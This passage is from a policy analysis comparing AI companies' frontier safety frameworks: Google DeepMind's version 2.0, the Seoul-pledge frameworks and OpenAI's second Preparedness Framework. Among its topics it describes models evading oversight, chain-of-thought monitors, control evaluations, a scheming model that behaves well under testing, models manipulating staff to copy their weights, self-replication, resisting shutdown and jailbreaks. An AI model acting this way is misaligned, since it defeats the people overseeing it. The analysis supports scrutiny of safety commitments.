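The promise covers only "general availability", meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. Google DeepMind can offer a restricted preview, or use the model internally, without an approved safety case. The old third level had included some protection against internal misuse, such as automated monitoring of large internal deployments, and a goal of keeping the number of incidents below a figure fixed in advance. Version 2.0 requires only that risk be at an "appropriate" level,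 as judged by people who work for the company.

### Deceptive alignment

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind listed misaligned AI as a possible subject for future work. Version 2.0 has two CCLs for it, both about instrumental reasoning, which here means a model's ability to work out how to get around its overseers.

A model reaches the first level when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. The proposed safeguard is an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and flags signs of scheming. In an interview with Semafor, Helen King, Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, compared this written reasoning to a school exam in which pupils have to explain their thinking. The monitor is useful only if the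 dangerous reasoning appears in what the model writes.

Google DeepMind expects developers to argue for a model's safety in one of two ways. They can show that the model is below the first CCL and so lacks the ability to do substantial damage, or that a monitor would catch the model even if it were trying to cause it. To support the second argument, they run a control evaluation, in which testers act out sabotage attempts and see whether the monitor detects them. Once neither argument holds, the model has reached the second CCL. The framework offers no safeguard for that level, only a statement that research is under way.

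Google DeepMind called this approach "industry leading". It widened the framework's scope but committed the company to little. The company wrote that monitoring "may be applied" at the first CCL, that AI developers "should" write the safety cases, and that the whole section represented "one possible approach". If a model reached the first CCL, the company could leave it unmonitored without breaking a promise. The section's value was that it published a definition of the danger, which others could criticise and later versions could turn into a requirement.

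### What became of the autonomy domain

The new CCLs partly replaced an old one. Version 1.0 had an autonomy threshold for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind had warned that such a model could cause large and unpredictable harm if misused, and that its activity might be especially hard to constrain.

Version 2.0 has no autonomy domain. In a footnote, the company wrote that its section on misalignment now covered most of the advanced risk from autonomy. For misuse of an autonomous model, its unpublished analysis suggested that SL2 security would be adequate and that no heightened deployment safeguards would be needed.

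The two new thresholds measure a model's ability to evade oversight, so a model could cross one without being able to support itself. A model that could earn money, rent servers and copy itself openly might cross neither if it couldn't evade oversight. Google DeepMind disclosed that it had removed the old domain and explained why, but the change narrowed the framework's scope.

The company removed another threshold without saying so in the announcement or the framework. Version 1.0 had two for biological weapons, one for helping non-experts develop known threats and one for helping experts, at PhD level or above, develop new ones. The CBRN threshold in version 2.0 extends to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons but covers only "a low-resourced actor". That could include a lone expert with little money but excludes a well-funded team of experts.

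Several of the remaining thresholds became easier for a model to reach. The first cyber threshold had required full automation of opportunistic attacks, which the second version lists as only one example of how a model might cut their cost. The other cyber threshold had covered only amateurs carrying out severe attacks. It now covers attackers of any skill and requires a tenfold saving, measured against the AI tools of 2024. For complete automation of AI research, Google DeepMind had specified "a fraction of human labor costs" and now requires only a competitive cost.

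The lower threshold for AI research hardly changed, although its example went from tripling the pace of algorithmic progress to doubling the pace of AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's estimates of yearly growth from computing power, algorithms and improvements after training allow a rough comparison of the two. If algorithms improved at three times their usual pace and nothing else changed, overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast, measured on a logarithmic scale. If improvements after training also count as algorithmic, the figure is about 2.2 times.

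### Testing, pausing and approval

Google DeepMind loosened its testing schedule in version 2.0. The earlier version said the company tested its models periodically, while the new one says it "intend[s]" to test the most powerful ones "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. The company also dropped the sixfold compute trigger and the aim of testing after every three months of fine-tuning. Lue's point about models that improve while answering questions could justify dropping a trigger based largely on training, but it does not explain why the company dropped the three-month interval.

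Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" for each CCL, which should flag a model that might reach the CCL before the next round of tests. Without a published interval between tests, an outsider cannot judge whether the threshold leaves a wide enough margin.

Version 2.0 also weakened the pause commitment. The earlier version let the company choose between a hold and additional protocols, but it at least stated the purpose, which was to ensure that no model reached a CCL without appropriate security. In version 2.0, the response plan "may involve" a hold. The safety case makes up for this at general release, but it does not stop the company from continuing to train a model whose weights it cannot yet protect.

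Version 1.0 had not named anyone to approve response plans. Under version 2.0, corporate bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council will review and approve them. The AGI Safety Council will also periodically review how the company carries out the framework. The company thus commits to having the plans approved, but the words "such as" let it choose another body. All three councils are internal, and version 3.0 no longer names them, as Zhu notes.

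Google DeepMind also moved from "exploring" how to alert outside bodies to aiming to inform governments. It aims to do so if a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and if sharing the information would help the development of safe AI. It did not promise to tell the public.

| Clause | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Force of the new text | Direction |
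|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release after a misuse CCL | No safeguards assigned | Approved safety case | Commitment | Tighter |
| Response plans | No approving body | Internal body approves | Commitment | Tighter |
| Security for each CCL | Not assigned | SL2 to SL4 | Recommendation | Slightly tighter |
| Informing governments | Under exploration | If risk is unmitigated | Aim | Slightly tighter |
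| Deceptive alignment | Future work | Two CCLs, monitoring at the first | Mostly research aim | Slightly tighter |
| Testing schedule | Sixfold compute, three months | "Regularly" | Intention | Looser |
| Safeguards not ready | Hold or further protocols | Possible hold | Option | Looser |
| Autonomy | One CCL | Removed | None | Looser |
| Expert bioweapons | One CCL | Removed | None | Looser |
| Rivals' conduct | No effect | May affect adoption | Option | Looser |

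The second version tightened the framework most at public release, where Google DeepMind accepted a condition specific enough that a breach would be clear. It loosened the framework for the earlier stages of development and testing. The company's announcement focused on the additions and mentioned only one of the loosening changes, the removal of the autonomy domain.

### The first frameworks

The deadline under the Seoul pledge was 10 February, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. Naver, a South Korean internet company, and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, had published their frameworks well before then. The table combines dates and clauses collected by Zhu with METR's March 2025 reading of the texts. Its last column shows where METR found conditions for stopping if safeguards were inadequate.

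| Company | Date | Distinguishing commitment | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Aims to test quarterly, and sooner after a sixfold gain in performance | Release |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | Will develop detailed tests for dangerous abilities before deploying frontier coding models | Development |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Will stop development if a model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario and the risk cannot be mitigated | Both |
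| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Will monitor for abilities that help people with introductory biology make weapons | Both |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Will discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Both |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | Development team will apply safeguards once a model crosses a threshold | Release |
| xAI (draft) | 10 February 2025 | Plans to publish an updated version within three months | None |
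| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | Manages risks to business customers, such as insecure code | None |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | Sorts models by capability, intended use and autonomy | None |

A provision for updating the framework was the only element METR found in all twelve frameworks, including the three older ones. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, although the Seoul pledge had called for thresholds of intolerable risk.

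The companies that did set thresholds chose different levels. In the text METR quotes, Microsoft's "high" level for CBRN weapons covers a model that gives meaningful help with a known threat to someone with, for example, a science degree, or with a new threat to an expert. A model meets Magic's threshold only if its help would let a non-expert synthesise a viable pandemic agent or an expert synthesise a novel threat. A model that helped a biology graduate make a known toxin could therefore be "high" at Microsoft and remain below Magic's threshold.

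Unlike the other companies, Meta (2025) started from outcomes instead of abilities. It listed six catastrophes, three from cyberattacks or fraud and three from chemical or biological weapons, and described scenarios that could lead to them. A model is at the "critical" level if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. It is at the "high" level if it provides significant help but doesn't make the scenario possible. Meta promised to stop developing a model at the critical level if it could not mitigate the risk, and not to release a model at the high level.

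Meta's framework allows the company to lower a model's rating from "critical" to "high". Suppose a model enables a small group to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure. Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe, such as the difficulty of producing enough of the agent. If it finds one, it adds a scenario about that barrier to the framework and reassesses the model. This is reasonable in that a person who can complete one step of a plot may still fail at the next. But it allows Meta to rewrite the definition of "critical" after a model has met it, when the company has most to gain from a lower rating.

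Meta also qualified its security commitment at the critical level, promising protection against hacking and theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The entry for the high level, where the danger is smaller, has no such qualification.

### Why a weak first framework still counts as tightening

Before publishing their frameworks, these companies had signed the Seoul pledge but had mostly not said which abilities worried them or what they would do about them. A first framework turns at least part of that general promise into commitments that outsiders can check, such as Meta's promise to withhold "high" models. Even a vague framework gives critics something to compare with the next version, and if a company later deletes a clause, saved copies will show the change.

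How much a first framework tightens a company's obligations depends on its wording. xAI (2025) applied its draft only to future models "not currently in development", so it placed no limit on any model the company was then selling or training. METR quotes xAI's intention to use benchmarks that "could be used" to measure dangerous abilities. Wording like this adds almost nothing to what the company must do. A first framework is stricter than having none, but one without thresholds falls short of the Seoul pledge, and publishing it should not count as keeping that pledge.

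On 19 February, the Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, similarly found that most of the sixteen original signatories had failed to meet some part of the pledge, including Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral AI.

Ten of the sixteen original signatories appear on METR's list of twelve companies. The other two on the list, Magic and NVIDIA, were not original signatories. IBM and Samsung published documents that METR described as similar but did not count as frameworks. METR listed nothing for the remaining four signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and China's Zhipu, in March 2025 or in its update that December. The pledge's general wording remained their only commitment of this kind, and they set no thresholds of their own.

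Deciding which elements such short texts contain also involves judgement. In its December update, METR found conditions for halting development in NVIDIA's framework and deployment safeguards in Cohere's. It had found neither in March, and Zhu's collection contains only one version of each framework.

### Edits without a new version number

Some companies replaced their files without changing the version label. Zhu found nine such replacements across all the companies and years in the study, most with trivial differences. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname in February 2025, and in March it added a page recording that it had repaired a link. Microsoft fixed broken text. Magic had updated the comparison scores behind its policy's trigger of 50 per cent on a coding benchmark, but did not change the trigger.

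Zhu judged only two differences material, and both were in Meta's replacement file of 28 March 2025. The original framework covered Meta's forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The new file omitted "match or", so it no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones. Meta still labelled the file version 1.1 and published no account of the change.

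Meta may have made this edit simply to correct a contradiction, since the glossary in the original file already defined frontier AI as models that "exceed" existing capabilities. It still chose the narrower scope. The argument that a model no better than its rivals adds little danger is less convincing for a company that intended to keep releasing its models openly. If the best existing model is available only through its owner's servers, the owner can filter requests and block users, but once Meta releases the weights of an equally capable model, anyone can remove the safeguards.

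Meta's other material edit changed its promise not to release a "high" model from covering models that gave significant help towards a catastrophic outcome to covering those that gave such help towards a threat scenario. This probably tightened the promise, because a scenario is only one part of the path to a catastrophe and a model can more easily contribute to it. The edit also brought the promise into line with the definition of "high" elsewhere in the framework. The Seoul pledge called for a public explanation of changes. Meta gave none for changing the scope of its whole framework, although Google DeepMind had given one for a broken link.

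xAI replaced its draft after ten days. Zhu traced 42 commitments from the file of 10 February to that of 20 February and found one material change, a weakening, with no explanation from the company. The second file, in which xAI (2025) still called the text its "first draft iteration", repeated the plan to publish an update within three months. Even counted from the later date, that period ended on 20 May. The final version did not appear until 20 August.

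## April 2025: OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework and the removal of persuasion

OpenAI did not write a new framework for the Paris summit, and its progress report (OpenAI, 2025) still relied on the Beta of December 2023. Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced the Beta on 15 April.

OpenAI explained that its models had so far been too weak to cause severe harm even without safeguards. It expected this to change soon, so it needed to plan its safeguards as carefully as its tests. New reasoning methods also let it improve a model without a major training run, and it wanted automated tests that could keep pace with more frequent releases. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". This meant removing persuasion, one of the framework's four Tracked Categories, and parts of two others.

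### The five criteria

In the Beta, OpenAI had chosen its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Version 2 has an explicit test for including a risk, based partly on Meta's framework, with five criteria that must all be met, including severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The Beta had the same economic threshold but referred only to "many individuals" for deaths and injuries.

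| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path from the model's ability to severe harm | Probably, for example through elections |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful, since tests of opinion change don't measure the harm that follows |
| Severe | A plausible scenario with harm on the defined scale | Only if the manipulation leads to something else, such as a war |
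| Net new | An outcome that existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not produce at that scale or cost, or for that attacker | Probably, if skilled one-to-one persuasion becomes almost free |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Usually not |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because OpenAI never went through the criteria one by one. It wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and the same sentence referred to its definition of severe harm.

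In the Beta framework, OpenAI rated a model "medium" for persuasion if it could be as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A "high" model would be as effective as a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A "critical" model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human work, and OpenAI was concerned that a model could produce it at almost no cost.

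Suppose a party uses a "high" model to talk to millions of undecided voters and wins an election it would otherwise have lost. The new government might start a war or wreck the economy, but that would take months or years, and courts, journalists or voters could intervene first. The harm would not be instantaneous and might not be irremediable, so persuasion at this level most clearly fails the fifth criterion. It may also fail the third, because the severity of the harm would depend on what the winners did with their power.

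### What OpenAI offered instead

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and addressed it through its ordinary rules instead. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibits the use of its products to manipulate political views. The company also restricts the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are.

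None of these measures commits OpenAI to testing persuasion before release or withholding a model that is too persuasive. Version 2 has no equivalent of the sequence that the Beta used as its first worked example of the whole process. In that example, a newly trained model reaches "high" for persuasion, OpenAI holds back its release, the security team protects it from theft by foreign disinformation groups, and OpenAI releases it only once safeguards have brought the risk down to "medium".

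Usage policies also apply only to people. The Beta's sample tests included a model trying to persuade OpenAI employees to copy its weights to a new location or run code with a hidden backdoor. A ban on political campaigning doesn't stop a model from manipulating its own developers. Version 2's new Research Categories cover some of this danger, including models that deceive their overseers or carry out social engineering, but these categories have no thresholds of their own.

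### The dispute over persuasion

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected reactions for Fortune magazine in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and two other research centres, said the decision "ignores context", because persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, people with little understanding of AI, or people in authoritarian states. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought it was a mistake to downgrade deception while models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue.

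Radsch objects partly to the scale of harm in the definition. A model that manipulates one child does terrible damage without coming near thousands of deaths, and OpenAI acknowledged that its other safety work had to deal with harms below that level. Large-scale manipulation is a harder problem for OpenAI, because the speed of a harm has little to do with its size. A slow campaign that brought a violent government to power could kill far more people than a sudden cyberattack.

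A model at the Beta's "critical" level could convince almost anyone of almost anything. The harm it caused might well be irremediable, which would satisfy the fifth criterion. OpenAI can reply that slow harms leave time for a remedy, but remedies for manipulation depend on people noticing it and judging it correctly, and such a model could also convince them that nothing needed remedying.

OpenAI applied this criterion less strictly to another risk. It kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category because a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities was "potentially irremediable" and could have harmful consequences that were hard to predict. That harm is also indirect, since it comes only after the acceleration. If being potentially irremediable was enough for self-improvement to qualify, OpenAI needed to explain why extreme persuasion did not.

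The case for removing persuasion is stronger at lower levels. OpenAI said many of the problems need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It pointed to its seat on the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition that develops standards for recording where images and other media come from, and to its support for state laws on the same subject in Florida and California. If a company refuses to help a propagandist, it achieves little if the propagandist can use another company's model, whereas a labelling standard can cover many products. Labels are less useful against persuasion by conversation, since a person who opens a chatbot already knows that an AI is writing the replies.

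A safety researcher at another organisation, who asked not to be named, told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with disinformation. He said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter ailabwatch, also supported the removal. Its author was somewhat worried about models' ability to manipulate and deceive, but less about the changes of opinion OpenAI had focused on.

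Goldman and Kahn cited existing research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories. The result supports the Beta's premise that a conversation with a model can shift even a firmly held belief. It doesn't show that a model could swing an election, and the persuasion in this case was beneficial. A threshold is hard to set partly because a test that measures how far people change their minds doesn't distinguish a model that corrects false beliefs from one that spreads them.

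The difficulty of measuring persuasion would have justified moving it to the Research Categories, as OpenAI did with nuclear risk, but it does not explain why OpenAI left persuasion out of both groups. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems came close to posing them. Thirteen months after version 2, OpenAI listed "Harmful manipulation" among the risk tiers in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

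### Nuclear risk, autonomy and the unknown

OpenAI created the Research Categories for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all five criteria. For each category, it promises to explain how the harm could happen, work on ways to measure the ability, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The actions that might follow are listed under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI has no specific duty to withhold a model that shows a dangerous ability in one of these categories.

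OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in this group. It argued that much of the knowledge needed to build a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can study the risk fully outside a classified setting. These are good reasons for doubting that a company can test for nuclear risk on its own. OpenAI did not suggest that the harm would be small, and said it would consult US national security officials.

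OpenAI split the Beta's model autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement remained a Tracked Category. Long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long attack without human direction, became a Research Category. So did autonomous replication and adaptation, a model's ability to survive, copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown. OpenAI said it needed different tests for these abilities and did not yet understand the threats from the two research areas well enough to track them.

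Separate tests make sense, but the split removed a firm limit on development. Under the Beta, a model was "critical" if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, or if it could steal its own weights under the security then in place. OpenAI could not continue developing such a model until safeguards had reduced the risk. Under version 2, OpenAI might respond to a model that can replicate itself by making replication a Tracked Category, and it would have to define a threshold after discovering the ability.

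OpenAI also dropped its separate treatment of "unknown unknowns". In the Beta, it had promised to search continually for new kinds of catastrophic risk, given unknown unknowns a row on its sample scorecard, and made its Preparedness team responsible for proposing new categories. Under version 2, OpenAI reviews its categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. ailabwatch welcomed the change because, it said, the category had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it. The scorecard row was odd, since nobody can grade a model on a risk that nobody has identified. The promise to keep looking was more useful, and the new criteria work against it, because a risk without a known causal path fails the first criterion.

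### Thresholds without "low" and "medium"

Version 2 has only two levels. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and Critical capability if it creates a meaningful risk of a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they played no part in its work.

Each threshold is now tied to a threat model, which describes how a person or the model itself could use a particular ability to cause severe harm. The Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models, and OpenAI states the harm it fears and the safeguards it expects to need for each threshold. This ties the tests more closely to their purpose. OpenAI also raised some thresholds and lowered others.

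| Threshold | Beta | Version 2 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, High | An expert can develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training can create any CBRN threat | Someone with basic training can create a known biological or chemical threat | Looser |
| Weapons, Critical | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, anyone at all can create a known one, or the model can complete the whole process with equipment | As before, without "anyone at all" and for biological threats only in the last case | Looser |
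| Cyber, High | Develops high-value exploits against hardened targets alone, or executes a detailed attack plan alone | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, including by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets | Probably tighter |
| Cyber, Critical | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in all software projects, or devises and executes new attack strategies alone | The same, but in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tighter |
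| AI research, Critical | Conducts AI research fully autonomously, such as finding a way to halve the computing needed | Is a superhuman research agent, or makes generational progress five times faster for several months | Looser |

OpenAI made the weapons threshold stricter in one way. It now compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so better public chatbots do not raise the baseline. But a model that helped an expert create a weak novel pathogen would have been "high" under the Beta, and it no longer meets the description of either level in the new framework.

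The second test for AI research could also give a late warning. OpenAI's example is a step as large as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in four weeks. If that pace must last three months before OpenAI recognises it, AI will have advanced about three such steps by then. OpenAI calls this test a lagging indicator and pairs it with a leading one, the arrival of a superhuman research agent. A model that could do all the work of an ordinary researcher would be Critical under the Beta but might fall short of "superhuman" under version 2.

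The cyber change had practical consequences in September 2026, when OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. OpenAI described Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which closely follows the 2025 wording. The corresponding clause in the Beta required a model to do this in all software, although Astra might still have met the Beta's alternative test, which concerned new attack strategies.

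### Better tests for safeguards

Under the Beta, OpenAI planned to run the same tests before and after adding safeguards, and the grade after safeguards decided whether it could release the model. A model could therefore appear safe because it refused to answer. For example, a model that can explain how to fix a failed attempt to grow a pathogen would score close to zero on direct questions about this once OpenAI trained it to refuse them. A user could still get the answers with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the refusals.

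In the new changelog, OpenAI itself called this approach "flawed". Its staff now write a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and, if the model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report on whether the protections work. OpenAI acknowledged the parallel with the reports Anthropic had introduced in October 2024. To prepare a Safeguards Report, staff work through these steps:

1. They list the plausible ways in which the proposed release could lead to severe harm.
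2. They choose safeguards against each one.
3. They decide how to measure whether each safeguard works, and what result it has to achieve.
4. They estimate the remaining risk and record the limits of their evidence.

For a model that can help with biological weapons, testers might measure how much effort an attacker needs to get past its refusals, how reliably monitoring systems detect dangerous requests, and how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak. If OpenAI restricts the model to trusted users, testers might check whether banned users can open new accounts. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders make the final decision.

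ailabwatch considered the new method valid and the old one deeply confused. But its author pointed out that OpenAI had not said how much assurance was enough. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that would fit any level of danger. The Beta's "medium" grade had at least described the remaining ability. For weapons, it meant that a model could help people who were already experts but could not give anyone with basic training the ability to make a weapon. OpenAI improved the test and made the pass mark vaguer.

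Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones. The change is smaller than their report suggests, because the Beta's limit applied to risk after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with a "high" level of underlying ability if it judged that safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium".

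### Misaligned models and security

The Beta had only one sentence that would now count as an alignment requirement. It required OpenAI to have dependable evidence that a model with "critical" abilities would not start critically dangerous tasks unless someone explicitly told it to. Version 2 has a section on safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. These safeguards must be in place before OpenAI uses a model with High cyber capability on a large scale inside the company.

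OpenAI can make the case by showing that the model cannot act autonomously, that it reliably follows human values or instructions, that monitors would catch harmful actions, or that the model lacks the access it would need to cause harm. Staff can test the monitors by training an agent to be hostile, or playing the part of one, and checking how often the monitors detect it. They can also put a model under weaker versions of the real security controls to see whether it breaks out.

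Some of these claims are more convincing than others. OpenAI would accept tests of a model's behaviour, and even the record of earlier models, as evidence of alignment. ailabwatch objected that a scheming model could behave well during testing and take a catastrophic action only rarely after deployment. Such a model would pass a behavioural test, but testing the monitors might still show that it could get past them. Since OpenAI can rely on one or more of the claims, it may choose the weaker evidence. ailabwatch also wanted these safeguards to apply when a model reaches High capability in AI research, a level at which the framework requires only stronger security.

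The security rules became firmer. The Beta's list of measures began "This might require", while the new one begins "We will require the following practices for High capability models". OpenAI must restrict access by job function, have several people approve changes to critical infrastructure, keep staff on call at all hours, and regularly use outside auditors. OpenAI also promises to publish summaries of its security findings. Unlike Anthropic and Google DeepMind, it does not specify which attackers these measures should stop. ailabwatch argued that nobody can judge a level of security from general principles such as limiting access.

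### The halt at Critical level

For a model at the Critical level, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. No such standard existed in April 2025. The Beta had allowed development to continue if safeguards brought the risk down to "high", and it had made an exception for work that improved safety. Version 2 has no such exception, so its wording is stricter for the abilities it still covers, which no longer include persuasion, nuclear weapons or self-replication.

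The halt lasts at least until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards. A separate clause also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a written specification alone is not enough. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met both requirements.

OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any model became Critical, but version 2 was still in force in August 2026, when the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. Later that month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and that much of its research on Astra was still on hold until it could meet a tougher security standard. OpenAI had not defined in advance what would allow the work to resume.

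### What the changelog left out

OpenAI attached a twelve-item changelog to version 2. It lists the removal of persuasion, the move of nuclear risk, the new reports and the removal of the lower levels. It also lists a clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. The changelog omits several other changes.

The best known of these is in footnote 6. Models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantises from a model below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe their capability has increased significantly. Distilling a model means training another, usually smaller, model to imitate it. Fine-tuning means training it further on selected material, and quantising means storing its weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Zhu codes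 the footnote as a weakening that the changelog does not mention.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that the company no longer required safety tests for fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote on X, in a post that Goldman and Kahn quoted. He was still happy overall that OpenAI had updated the framework, which he noted it didn't strictly have to do.

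The fine-tuning promise in footnote 6 concerns models that OpenAI plans to release. In the Beta, OpenAI had also promised to test versions it had fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse, such as biology or hacking, to find out what a determined attacker could get from the original model. In version 2, OpenAI still tests versions that rarely refuse, but mentions fine-tuning for misuse only as an example of what to do if it releases a model's weights. According to ailabwatch, OpenAI had ignored its earlier promise. If so, the new text lowered the commitment to match existing practice and removed a promise that outsiders could have pressed OpenAI to keep.

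The exemption in footnote 6 is reasonable for a quantised copy, which is unlikely to be more capable than the original. It is riskier for a model that OpenAI has trained further on laboratory protocols, particularly if the original was just below the threshold. OpenAI would need a reason to suspect a significant increase in capability before it tested the new model, and a test is often the best way to find one. A short automated test for every fine-tuned model would have mostly solved this problem, and OpenAI was already building automated tests to keep up with frequent releases.

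The changelog and the announcement also omit a change to outside access. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases" so that outsiders could test its models in greater depth. Under version 2, it will work with third parties on evaluations if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". The clause doesn't mention governments. Zhu initially coded the promise as removed, then reclassified it as weakened because the discretionary clause partly overlaps with it.

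OpenAI also weakened its promise of independent audits. In the Beta, it committed to having qualified outsiders check its evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. Version 2 leaves outside evaluation to the company's judgement. ailabwatch called the new wording "weaker but more honest", because OpenAI had not carried out the audits it had promised.

Two further omissions concern the timing of tests and the board's oversight. The Beta required tests throughout training and whenever effective compute more than doubled. Version 2 requires them before deployment, and during development only if OpenAI forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk at that stage. The Beta also gave the board a monthly report and a say in appointments to the Safety Advisory Group. Version 2 drops both, though a board committee can still demand reports and the board can reverse decisions.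 The changelog includes governance as a clarification, without listing either removal.

The Beta called for at least one safety drill a year, so that staff could rehearse their response to a fast-moving emergency and find out whether it would hold up under pressure from the business or the company's culture. In the tenth item of the changelog, OpenAI announced that it would "deprioritize" drills in favour of continuous attacks on its safeguards, and version 2 no longer requires any drills. Whether these attacks can replace drills is open to dispute, since they show whether a model resists misuse but not whether executives would withdraw it in time.

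## Clauses that let a company relax when its rivals do

OpenAI titled the competitor clause in its second framework "Marginal risk". A model's marginal risk is the harm it adds when other companies' models already exist. OpenAI argued that a rival's dangerous, poorly protected model could raise the risk to everyone and so limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve.

### OpenAI's section 4.3

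The clause applies if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability in one of OpenAI's Tracked Categories, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI must be "able to rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
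- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to validate this claim.

If a rival publishes the weights of a model that can break into well-defended networks, OpenAI can download the model, measure what it can do and check how easily users can remove its refusals. OpenAI can't do any of this if the rival only uses the model internally, although the words "develop or release" cover that case too. The framework doesn't define rigorous confirmation or require anyone outside OpenAI to agree, so OpenAI itself makes the finding it would benefit from.

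The clause also covers Critical models. OpenAI lists its halt on developing such models among its safeguard guidelines, so it could arguably use the clause to end a halt early. Goldman and Kahn reported in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could allow that, but only if the rival also lacked comparable safeguards and OpenAI met every condition on the list.

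OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using section 4.3. Under section 4.2, its Safety Advisory Group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group reviews rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with public evidence of their safeguards. It could therefore accept weaker protection because a rival's model is already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment or keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may redact or summarise it.

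### From an emergency exception to a standing option

In 2023, Anthropic envisaged "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" only in an extreme emergency. Its example was a rogue state whose reckless AI development would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, where AI could help with the defence. A commercial rival with weak safeguards would not have met this description. Even in such an emergency, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

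Anthropic had also considered marginal-risk reasoning and rejected it in a footnote to version 1.0. It wrote that a model might later need fewer safeguards if society's defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find, but that it would not count information available from other companies' language models. Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", and wrote that a catastrophic risk from rivals' models did not make the same risk from its own models acceptable.

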